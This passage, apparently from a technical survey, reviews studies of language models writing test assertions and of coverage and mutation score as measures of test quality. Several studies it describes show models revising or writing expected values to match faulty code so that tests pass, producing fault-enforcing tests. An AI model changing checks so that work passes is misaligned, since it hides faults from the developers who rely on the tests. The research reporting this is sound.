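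When the model revises an expected value until its own program passes, that value is in effect a recorded output of the program. If the program is wrong, the revision can turn a right value into a wrong one. The average gains suggest that the program is right more often than the values revised to match it, at least on these problems. The approach is reasonable because the model writes the program from the description, without seeing the code under test.

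### What the code does and what it should do

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis tested whether models recognize a correct assertion when they are given the code and the code is wrong. They took correct assertions for 24 open-source Java projects, gave a model each assertion with either the correct code or a mutant, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The right answer was always yes, because a fault in the code does not change what the code should do. The table shows how often each model gave that answer when it was given the whole class and the method's documentation.

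| Model | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model did worse with the faulty code. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons before answering, was the most accurate general-purpose model in both columns but had the largest drop, 27 percentage points. This may be because it is better at working out whether an assertion agrees with the code, which gives the right verdict only when the code is correct.

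The researchers tried prompting GPT-4o-mini to summarise what the method does first and, separately, warning it that the code might be buggy. Neither change made much difference. When they asked a model why it had rejected one correct assertion, it answered that the method "is expected to return -2", although the correct value was the largest integer that Java can store. The researchers traced this answer to the code. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a verdict, but this one fits the pattern in the table.

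Names in a test also give clues about intended behaviour. A developer might call a test `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which almost states the expected result. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced test and variable names with generic ones such as `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. EvoSuite gives its tests similarly generic names, so a language model that writes assertions for EvoSuite's test inputs lacks these clues.

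This experiment measured how well models judge existing assertions. Models also wrote new assertions, but only for correct code. On correct code, a model that copies the code's behaviour and a model that understands the task would both produce passing assertions, so the results don't show which kind of model wrote them.

In one study, seeing the faulty code seemed to help language models write assertions that expose the fault. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 real faults from Java projects, each with a developer's test that exposes it. They deleted the assertions and had StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini write new ones, without a task description or a bug report. When the models saw only the rest of the test, their assertions failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one in 41% of cases. Adding the faulty method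 barely changed this rate (40%), but adding the whole faulty class raised it to 54%.

Much of the improvement probably came from assertions that compiled. A Java test that calls a method which doesn't exist will not compile, and the class shows which methods exist. The share of assertions that compiled rose from 49% to 76%. If the accuracy figures count every attempt, as they appear to, then about 83% of the compiling assertions were right when the models saw only the test, compared with 70% when they also saw the class. (The extra assertions that compiled may have been for harder cases, so this does not prove that the code misled the models.)

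The comments in a class can also specify how it should behave. One of the faults was in a constructor whose comment described a deep copy, which shares no data with the original, but the code shared some. Showing a model this class gives it both the fault and a description of the correct behaviour. When no task description exists, it may therefore be worth showing the model the code despite the risk.

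### Tests written before and after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou and Papadakis, joined by Florian Tambon, compared tests that five models wrote with and without the code. The problems came from three Python collections: HumanEval+, which adds many tests to HumanEval; MBPP, a set of introductory tasks; and BigCodeBench, whose harder tasks often require external libraries.

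The faults were the models' own mistakes. Each model wrote ten programs for every task, and the researchers ran them on the collection's reference tests. They kept programs that returned a wrong output and excluded those that crashed. They also excluded any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, since its fault would be too easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

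Each model then wrote tests in a fresh session, given the task description, the faulty program or both. The system prompted the model to repair tests that did not compile, but left tests with failing assertions unchanged.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after faulty code. The table shows how many percentage points lower the detection rate was for several other methods that kept the code in view, compared with using the description alone.

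| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-check | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

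For "summary first", the model summarised the code before writing tests. For "step-by-step reasoning", it first reasoned about the expected behaviour and the cases worth testing. For "self-check", it wrote the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. "Same conversation" imitates a programmer who asks an assistant for a program and then for tests. The researchers inserted the faulty program as the model's earlier reply, so that every method faced the same faults. (The means here come from the figures for each model. The paper's text gives lower averages for two columns, 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning and 11.7 for the same conversation.)

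All of these losses were statistically significant, and none of the methods came close to eliminating the gap. Step-by-step reasoning widened it for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding the task description to a prompt that contained the code also helped little. Tests written from both detected on average only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. The tests mostly seem to have matched what the program did, even when the prompt also described the correct behaviour.

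The assertions are the likely cause of this result, because the other differences between the test suites do not explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-check, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults with the self-check. The suites written from the description executed between 96% and 99% of the lines, and most of the others did about as well. The description-only tests detected the most faults even though they often triggered the fewest. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination and didn't check the assertions one by one.

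If this is right, reading the code can help a model choose inputs that trigger the fault, but it can also make the model worse at predicting the correct outputs. One could then let a model read the code to choose inputs, and use a separate session, given only the description, to write the expected outputs. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

Even when the model could not see the code, its tests missed about three quarters of the faults. The selection favoured subtle faults, and the model that wrote the tests had already made a mistake on the same task. If it misread the description when writing the program, it may misread it the same way when writing the tests. For a judge, this suggests that a fresh session gives only part of the independence that a separate tester would.

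The researchers also tested whether the advantage depends on a good description. They repeated the comparison on MBPP with three weakened versions of each task: one left out information, one used vaguer words, and one changed the syntax and formatting. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code. Some models did better with the weakened descriptions than with the originals. MBPP's tasks are simple and common, so the models may have filled the gaps from their own knowledge, which would be harder for a task with unusual rules.

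All the programs in this experiment were faulty, but a judge also reads correct candidates, and expected values copied from those are right. The 25% and 14% therefore measure how many faults the tests detect, and a judge's accuracy in choosing between candidates could change by a different amount.

### Oracles from business requirements

Ma and Eisty tested the description-only approach on real software in a small pilot study of ten faults from the Lang project in Defects4J. For each fault, they used the developers' repair to write a business requirement that described the corrected behaviour in everyday language. Five models received this requirement, along with the method's name and its input and output types, but no source code or example results. Each model wrote Java code to compute the expected result for any input, and the researchers compared the code's results with those of their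 own reference oracle and the actual program.

DeepSeek-V3's expected results matched the reference in 89% of cases on average, Llama-3's in 87%, Qwen-3's in 84%, Gemma-3n's in 71% and Mistral-7B's in 66%. For every model except Gemma-3n, they matched the requirement two to three percentage points more often than they matched the program. Differences this small do not mean much with only ten faults, and a model that was not given the code cannot copy from it anyway.

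The results varied more from fault to fault. Every model handled a rule about time zones perfectly, but none did well on a rule for choosing a numeric type from the number of digits. The researchers also had ChatGPT rate how technical and how ambiguous each requirement was, but found no clear relationship between the ratings and accuracy. They suggest models do best when the required behaviour resembles common programming patterns from their training data.

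The requirements were probably more helpful than most task descriptions. Ma and Eisty wrote them after seeing the repairs, so each one describes the behaviour that the original developers got wrong. An ordinary description may not mention that behaviour. The researchers also wrote the reference oracles, so even a reasonable alternative reading of a requirement would have counted as a mistake.

### Keeping only the tests that pass

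Faulty code can also affect the expected results after the model has written a test. Many tools for generating regression tests run each new test on the current code. If the test fails, they prompt the model to revise it, and if it still fails after several attempts, they discard it. Suppose a model correctly writes `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`. The tool runs the test on the faulty median function and reports that the function returned 3. The model changes 2.5 to 3, the test passes, and the tool keeps it. The test no longer reveals the fault, and it would fail if someone corrected the function.

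Charoosaei and colleagues measured the results of such a process in October 2026. They took 145 pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit to a project) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are large Python projects for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They produced 60,780 mutants by making small changes to the functions that each pull request had modified and to other methods of the same classes. They kept only the mutants that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could detect within eight attempts when given both the original and the changed function.

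Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each remaining fault. It received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and a list of the differences, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the faulty code and executed the lines the pull request had changed. The researchers kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which ordinary tools would have discarded, so that they could classify them.

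| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, the routine that searches for the best parameter values. The default call, which should work, now raised an error. The generated test passed only if this call raised an error, so repairing the code would make the test fail. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests checked for an error of some kind. Without these, fault-enforcing tests were still at least 2.6 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

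The usual rule of keeping only passing tests would have made the outcome worse, because it would have removed every fault-revealing test. Fault-enforcing tests would then make up 21% of the suite for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

The rule has a practical reason, though, because most of the failing tests were wrong. Of the tests that still failed after six turns, about one in seven revealed the fault for SciPy, and about one in nine for the other two projects. If tools reported each failing test as a possible fault, as Charoosaei and colleagues recommend, a developer would have to look at seven to nine failures at these rates to find one real fault.

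The researchers did not run a version without the rule, so the experiment cannot show how many fault-enforcing tests began with a correct assertion that the model later changed. They consider the rule a partial cause, along with the model's tendency to take the code's behaviour as intended. *On the risk of coding before testing* supports the second cause, because showing models faulty code reduced detection even though the system never asked them to revise failing assertions. Neither experiment alone shows how many more fault-enforcing tests a model writes because it has read a faulty program, since that study didn't count such tests and Charoosaei and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without the code.

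Once a project has accepted a test that enforces a fault, later changes rarely correct it. The researchers followed 2,480 faults, each with one such test, through up to 49 later pull requests. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven tests began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

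The exact percentages may not apply to other settings. Injected faults differ from developers' mistakes, and many of the faults that the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. The results also varied widely between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests ran from 8.4% to 26.2%. In each project, however, the interval for fault-enforcing tests was entirely above the interval for fault-revealing tests.

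Model size is another limit. Charoosaei and colleagues used one small model, and most of the models in the July experiment were also small or inexpensive versions. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass, which the researchers suggest could make the problem worse. GPT-5-mini's large drop on faulty code is a reason not to assume that better reasoning will solve the problem.

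A test-writing judge can make the same mistake if it runs its tests on a candidate program and then revises or discards the ones that fail. If it does this to every failing test, it will have no grounds for rejecting the program. Fixing tests that don't compile, as the July experiment did, avoids this problem because it doesn't change the expected results.

The weak tests in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment had a different problem. They ran the lines that the pull request had changed, as the tool required, but passed on both the faulty and the correct code. Between 41% and 70% of all the generated tests were weak in this way. Sometimes the fault may have been elsewhere in the function or in another method of the class, where the test did not reach it. Other tests may have run the faulty line without exposing the fault.

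## Coverage and mutation score as measures of a test suite

Charoosaei and colleagues' rule that each test must run the changed lines is a coverage requirement. Coverage, the most common measure of how thorough a suite is, is the share of a program that the suite runs. The mutation score is a more demanding measure. It is the share of small deliberate faults, called mutants, that the suite detects. A tester can compute either one from a program and its tests, without a correct version or a list of known faults. Both are proxies for the number of real faults the tests reveal.

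Research on tests written by language models relies heavily on coverage and mutation score as stand-ins for the ability to detect faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) lists 16 evaluations of models as test writers. Fifteen measured coverage and five measured mutation score, but only four counted the real faults that the tests detected.

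### Statements, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that a test suite runs. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of the program's branches that the suite takes. To reach 100% branch coverage, the tests must make every `if` condition true at least once and false at least once.

Such an expression can combine several conditions, which are the smallest parts that are true or false on their own. For example, a programmer might write the leap year rule as `(year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0`, where `%` gives the remainder of a division. This expression is false for 2023 and true for 2024, so testing those two years gives full branch coverage without checking either rule about centuries.

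Condition coverage is stricter. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used a version called modified condition coverage, which requires 2ⁿ tests for an expression with n conditions, one for each combination of true and false. The leap-year rule has three conditions, which give eight combinations. Only four can occur, because every multiple of 400 is a multiple of 100 and every multiple of 100 is a multiple of 4. Modified condition coverage closely resembles MC/DC, which the aviation standard DO-178B requires for the most critical aircraft software. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For leap years, this requires a year like 1900, where the rule about 100 makes the result false, and a year like 2000, where the rule about 400 makes it true.

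None of these criteria helps with the faulty median. The function has a single statement and no conditions, so the test `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` reaches 100% coverage and misses the fault. A correct version would need a condition such as `if len(xs) % 2 == 0`, and the same test would then take only one of the two branches. Full branch coverage would also require a list of even length. Coverage therefore reveals the missing input only when the code already handles even-length lists.

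Coverage also depends only on the inputs. Three tests that call `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` and expect 2.5, 3 and 2 have the same coverage, although the first reveals the fault, the second enforces it and the third is invalid.

### Mutation analysis step by step

The mutation score does depend on the assertions. To compute it, a tester or a tool goes through these steps:

1. Run the suite on the program as it stands. Every test has to pass, so the tester removes or changes any test that fails.
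2. Make the mutants, each with one small change. The types of change are called mutation operators. Common ones alter a constant, negate a condition or delete a method call.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed that mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, since no test can kill them.
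5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of mutants that remain.

The university course notes *Lecture 2* give an example of an equivalent mutant. A function returns `a` if `a < b` and otherwise returns `b`. Changing `<` to `<=` affects only the case where the two numbers are equal, so the function still returns the same value.

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, and checking the surviving mutants by hand is slow and error-prone. Inozemtseva and Holmes used a common shortcut, treating a mutant as equivalent if the developers' complete test suite could not kill it. In one of their projects, this excluded 35% of the mutants, some of which probably revealed real gaps in the developers' tests.

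The following table shows four mutants of the faulty median and three tests that pass on it. The first two tests are correct, and the last one enforces the fault.

| Mutant | `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` | `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2 - 1]` | killed | killed | killed |
| `xs[len(xs)//2]` | survives | killed | survives |
| `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//3]` | survives | survives | killed |
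| `sorted(xs)[(len(xs)-1)//2]` | survives | survives | killed |

The two correct tests kill two of the four mutants, for a score of 50%. Adding the fault-enforcing test raises the score to 100%. It kills `len(xs)//3`, for example, because 4 divided by 3 and rounded down is 1, so the mutant returns 2 where the test expects 3. Adding the correct assertion, `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`, does not raise the score, because that test fails on the unchanged program and the first step removes it.

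A correct test can also kill the mutant `len(xs)//3`. For `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, the mutant returns 2, but the true median is 3. The last mutant agrees with the faulty program on every list of odd length. On lists of even length, it returns the smaller of the two middle values, while the faulty program returns the larger. An exact assertion that passes on the faulty program can kill this mutant only if it uses the larger middle value as the expected result, which is wrong. A suite of exact assertions therefore needs at least one wrong expected result to reach a perfect mutation score on this program.

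Mutation analysis can still help a careful person, because killing the last mutant requires a list of even length, and the person may then notice that the program returns 3 where it should return 2.5. But a tool that records outputs, or a model that copies what the code does, will record 3 as the expected output, and the mutant will still count as killed.

### Raw and normalised scores

A suite can miss a mutant because it never runs the changed line, or because it runs the line and doesn't notice the change. Inozemtseva and Holmes separate these cases by using two scores:

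raw score = mutants killed / all non-equivalent mutants

normalised score = mutants killed / non-equivalent mutants in code that the suite runs

They describe the raw score as a measure of breadth and the normalised score as a measure of depth. In their example, suite A covers 50% of a program and kills 80% of the mutants it covers, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly over the code, A has a raw score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B has 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. B scores higher because it runs more code, although A checks the code it runs more thoroughly. The normalised score can also fall when a tester adds a test that runs a lot of code but kills few of the mutants in it.

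### Why small changes might stand in for real faults

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward argued for mutation testing in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). Their argument relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so real faults tend to be small. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple faults will also detect most complex ones. According to *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies*, a simple change to a program's text may look nothing like a real fault, but under the second assumption it should still disturb the program's behaviour in a way that is coupled with real faults.

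The faulty median satisfies the first assumption reasonably well, since it is correct for every list of odd length. It is a harder case for the second, because repairing it means adding a rule for even lengths, and tests on lists of odd length can kill three of the four mutants above without triggering the fault.

Researchers have tested the coupling effect on real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that generated mutants were similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Their study used 38 faults in about 6,000 lines of code. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by looking at how many tests failed and why. Just under 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51%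 of the faults had at least one such mutant. By this standard, the coupling effect is real, but many faults have no close match among the mutants, and a mutation score gives the other 90% of mutants the same weight as the strongly coupled ones.

### Coverage, mutants and the size of the suite

Inozemtseva and Holmes asked whether suites with higher coverage kill more mutants. They took five large Java projects, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew random subsets of the developers' tests. For each project they made 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 where the project had enough), for a total of 31,000 suites.

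They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. A pair of suites agrees if the suite with higher coverage also has the higher mutation score. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, τ = (C − D)/(C + D). A value of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs agree, and 0 means half do. The table gives the results for statement coverage when suites of all sizes are mixed.

| Project | τ with normalised score | τ with raw score |
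|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| HSQLDB | −0.35 | 0.81 |
| JFreeChart | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Joda Time | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Most of these values are high. (HSQLDB's negative value means that its higher-coverage suites ran a lot of code but killed a smaller share of the mutants in it.) But a suite of 1,000 tests will nearly always run more code and kill more mutants than a suite of three, however good the individual tests are. Adding a test can never reduce coverage, the number of mutants killed or the number of faults detected. If a sample mixes suites of very different sizes, coverage and mutation score will rise together even if coverage gives no information about quality beyond what the number of tests gives.

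When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. The correlation for Joda Time dropped to essentially zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score was still useful, though it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Overall, coverage had a low correlation with the normalised score and a moderate one with the raw score. The type of coverage hardly mattered, because the three measures ranked the suites almost identically. The researchers concluded that developers can use low coverage to find where a program needs more tests, but can't assume that tests are good because coverage is high.

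The study measured success only by mutants, so it could not show how many real faults the suites would detect. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults and about 230,000 mutants in five Java programs totalling 321,000 lines. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests from before and after the repair. They also generated suites with EvoSuite, Randoop and a third tool, and checked whether suites that killed more mutants detected more real faults. The correlation was moderate to strong, and stronger than the one for statement coverage. They report that it also held independently of coverage, so it was not simply due to how much code a suite ran.

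Four years later, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). For each of 231 faults from the same collection, they pooled all the developers' tests with tests generated by EvoSuite and Randoop. From each pool they drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, and another 10,000 of mixed sizes. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was moderate to strong when suite sizes were mixed, but negligible to weak when size was fixed. They concluded that size was a confounding variable that drives both measures and produces most of the apparent link between them.

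### The case against fixing the size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, reject this conclusion. They argue in part that developers try to check certain behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that. If a developer adds tests to raise coverage, coverage is the cause and size is a result. Holding size fixed then removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. A fall in the correlation is therefore equally consistent with size being a result of coverage and with size being a confounder.

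Their other objection is statistical. A suite either detects a particular fault or it doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the fault and the score follows a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The limit is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

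Fixing the size often pushes p close to 0 or 1. Suppose a pool has N tests, K of which detect the fault, and a researcher draws n of them at random. The chance that at least one of the drawn tests detects the fault is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one fault in the Closure Compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests detected it. A random 10% of the pool includes at least one of them 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to 0.56. At larger sizes nearly every suite detects the fault, and the measured correlation falls towards zero however good the mutation score is as a guide. At the 10% size, 15% of all the faults had a limit below 0.1.

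One fault in the Lang project gives particularly clear evidence against the confounder theory. Only one test in the pool detected this fault. The correlation for it was 0.39 with suites of mixed sizes and between 0.57 and 0.70 with suites of fixed size. If size were producing the correlation, keeping size fixed should have lowered it.

Chen and colleagues then compared the measures by using them to choose tests, much as people do in practice. For each of the 231 faults, they picked developers' tests at random, keeping a test only if it raised coverage in one method, and only if it killed another mutant in the other. They recorded how often the growing suite detected the fault and how often a random suite of the same size did. Both methods beat random choice. Up to full coverage, choosing tests by coverage was at least as good as choosing them by mutants. After that point no test can raise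 coverage, and switching to mutants gave the best results.

This supports using the measures to choose tests, even though their correlations at fixed suite sizes look poor. But Chen and colleagues measured how well coverage and mutants select inputs and assertions from developers' tests, whose expected results were correct. A judge that writes its own tests has no guarantee that their expected results are correct.

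### Suites written by language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the studies of 2014 and 2018 with suites from 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They ran two of the models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 configurations. They took 318 faulty methods and their repaired versions from Defects4J, the collection of real Java faults that Shamshiri and colleagues used. Each configuration wrote one suite for each faulty method and one for its repaired version, which produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests in total.

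Each model received the method and the surrounding code, such as the class's fields and constructor, but no separate description of the task.

In the main analysis, the researchers gave the models the repaired version, as in regression testing. To look at a single model, they drew 100 methods at random, averaged the coverage and mutation scores of that model's suites for them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The draws with higher coverage hardly did better, with correlations mostly below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Mixing the suites of all the models gave slightly higher correlations, nearly all below 0.4.

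The results changed when they averaged each configuration over all the methods and compared the 13 averages. The table shows these correlations, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Measure | With raw mutation score | With real faults detected | With real faults, 10 tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.676 | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Branch coverage | 0.821 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
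| Modified condition coverage | 0.541 (n.s.) | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Raw mutation score | – | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Normalised mutation score | – | 0.493 (n.s.) | 0.532 (n.s.) |

Models whose suites had higher branch coverage also had suites that killed more mutants and detected more real faults. Branch coverage predicted real-fault detection as well as the raw mutation score, which takes far more computation because the suite has to run on every mutant. The three kinds of coverage were not interchangeable here, although they were in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study.

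The number of tests made little difference. Its correlation with the raw mutation score was 0.03 across all suites and a non-significant 0.19 between models. Fixing the number of tests at 10 barely changed the results for real faults (last column), although with three tests the figure for branch coverage fell to 0.679. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of tests mattered little because a model writes as many as a method seems to need, usually about ten, whereas the earlier studies mixed suites of three tests with suites of thousands.

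These figures are less reliable than they look, because they rest on only thirteen points, including two pairs that each come from a single model. They also depend on how the results are averaged. When all the branches and mutants are added up across methods, so that long methods count for more, the correlation between branch coverage and the raw mutation score drops from 0.821 to 0.246. In addition, a more capable model probably writes tests that reach more code and also writes better assertions, so coverage may rank the models correctly without being the reason that one detects more faults.

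The weak correlations for a single model also need careful interpretation, because each configuration wrote only one suite per method, so the random draws differ mainly in which methods they include. A draw can have low coverage because it contains complicated methods, whose faults might be easy or hard to detect for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues did not compare many suites for the same method, and a judge would need that comparison to decide which of two suites for one task to trust.

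Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce that compared about 250 Java projects with one another and found a strong correlation between statement coverage and the share of mutants killed. That same year, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites within each project and found a much weaker correlation. Coverage seems more useful for distinguishing a well-tested project from a neglected one, or a strong test writer from a weak one, than for ranking similar suites for the same code.

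### When the code is already faulty

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the suites that the models wrote from the faulty methods, measuring coverage on those methods. Coverage correlated weakly with detected faults for single models, for all suites together and between models. They did not compute mutation scores, because the required first step would have removed every test that revealed the fault.

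In one of their examples, a method in the Lang project should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored as different types of object. The faulty version returns false when one is a plain string and the other a `StringBuilder`, an object for assembling text. A model given the repaired version wrote a test that compared "abc" in both forms and expected true. When given the faulty version, the same model wrote a test with the same input but expected false. Both tests use an input that can reveal the fault, but the second passes only if the fault remains, and covering more of the faulty method would not have corrected the expected result.

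High coverage had also failed to bring high detection for Fraser and colleagues' testers and in the July 2026 experiment.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, from September 2026, examined the problem on a larger scale, using models to write both the programs and the tests. Five models produced 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four collections, some from the original task descriptions and some from versions with deliberate defects such as missing information. Of these, 73,785 behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input. Many of the faults were easy to expose, so the researchers kept only faults triggered by at most a quarter of the available tests, and then only the one hardest to expose for each model and task, which left 6,066.

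For each faulty program, they then simulated a tester who picks model-written tests at random from a pool, keeps each one that raises statement coverage, and stops when the kept tests have the same coverage as the whole pool. They did this 100 times per fault, and repeated the procedure for branch coverage and mutation score. On average, the suites selected by statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those selected by branch coverage 38.9%, and those selected by mutation score 32.2%, but the suites detected only 1% to 2% of the faults.

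No selection method could have done much better, because even running every test in the pool would have detected only 3% to 8% of the faults, depending on the collection, though it would have triggered 32% to 62% of them. The differences between the criteria were small, and which criterion did better varied from one collection to another. On NaturalCodeBench, the smallest of the four collections, no criterion clearly beat picking tests at random.

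The researchers then tried to improve the assertions. They took the inputs that had triggered a fault and had a model write the expected results from the task description, without seeing the faulty code. For suites selected by mutation score, this raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The best result came from GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. The selected inputs had triggered 77% of the faults there, so most of the triggered faults still went undetected.

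The improvement is somewhat hard to interpret because detection did not change for suites selected by statement or branch coverage. The researchers explain that they replaced only the assertions and left the inputs alone. That would keep the coverage the same, but it doesn't explain why better assertions didn't detect more faults in those suites. The gain should therefore be confirmed before anyone concludes that mutants are better than coverage at selecting tests with corrected assertions.

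They also suggest that models make different mistakes from people, because killing mutants did not lead to detecting these faults. The experiment gives only limited support for this. The researchers chose faults that few tests trigger, and hard human faults might have given similar results. The low detection rates also come mostly from wrong expected values, which would hide a fault whether a person or a model had made it.

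A judge that compares several candidates can use the coverage of one to find test inputs for the others. If one candidate for the median task has a separate branch for lists of even length, full branch coverage of that candidate requires such a list, and the judge can run the same list on the others. The faulty candidate would then be tested on an input that coverage of its own code does not require. The judge would still have to know that the correct answer for that list is 2.5.

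## How strong and how correct the assertions are

A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault makes a value in the program's state wrong, that wrong value affects an output, and an assertion checks that output. Coverage measures only the first of these four conditions.

Suppose a function `passed(xs)` uses the faulty median function and returns true if the median of a student's marks is at least 2. Every test below runs all the code in both functions.

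| Call | Expected result in the test | What happens on the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| `passed([1, 2, 3])` | True | The median is 2, which is correct, so nothing is corrupted |
| `passed([1, 2, 3, 4])` | True | The median is 3 instead of 2.5, but the output is still correct |
| `passed([0, 1, 2, 3])` | None | The median is 2 instead of 1.5 and the output is wrong, but nothing checks it |
| `passed([0, 1, 2, 3])` | True | The assertion accepts the wrong output |
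| `passed([0, 1, 2, 3])` | False | The test fails and reveals the fault |

Developers sometimes shrink a large test suite by deleting tests that add no coverage. *How do assertions impact coverage based test suite reduction* points out that this can make the suite worse at detecting faults, because two tests may run the same code but check different things.

A tester can sometimes catch a fault that doesn't affect the output by checking a value inside the program. Xiong, Hao and colleagues propose such checks in *Inner Oracles*, as assertions on internal states that apply to a single input. For `passed([1, 2, 3, 4])`, an assertion could require the median to be 2.5, and it would fail on a wrong median even though the function's output is correct.

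The table's third and fourth tests both miss the fault, one because it has no assertion and the other because its assertion expects the wrong answer. Adding assertions would help only with the first problem.

### Checked coverage

*Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) proposes checked coverage, the share of a program's statements that influence a value checked by an assertion. To compute it, a tool records a run of the tests and works backwards from each assertion. It includes any statement that set a value the assertion used, and any condition that decided whether such a statement ran. It then traces back from each included statement in the same way. The resulting set of statements is called a dynamic slice.

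Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers and also counts how often the program has called it. A test checks that the function returns 5 when given 5 and 4. The slice includes the comparison of the two numbers and the assignment of the larger one. It leaves out the counter, which ran but did not affect the result, and the assignment for the opposite case, which did not run. Of these four statements, the test runs three and checks two, so its statement coverage is 75% and its checked coverage is 50%.

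One test in Jaxen, a Java library for searching XML documents, ran 83% of the statements in a parser but checked nothing the parser returned, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding an assertion that the result was not null raised checked coverage to 65%.

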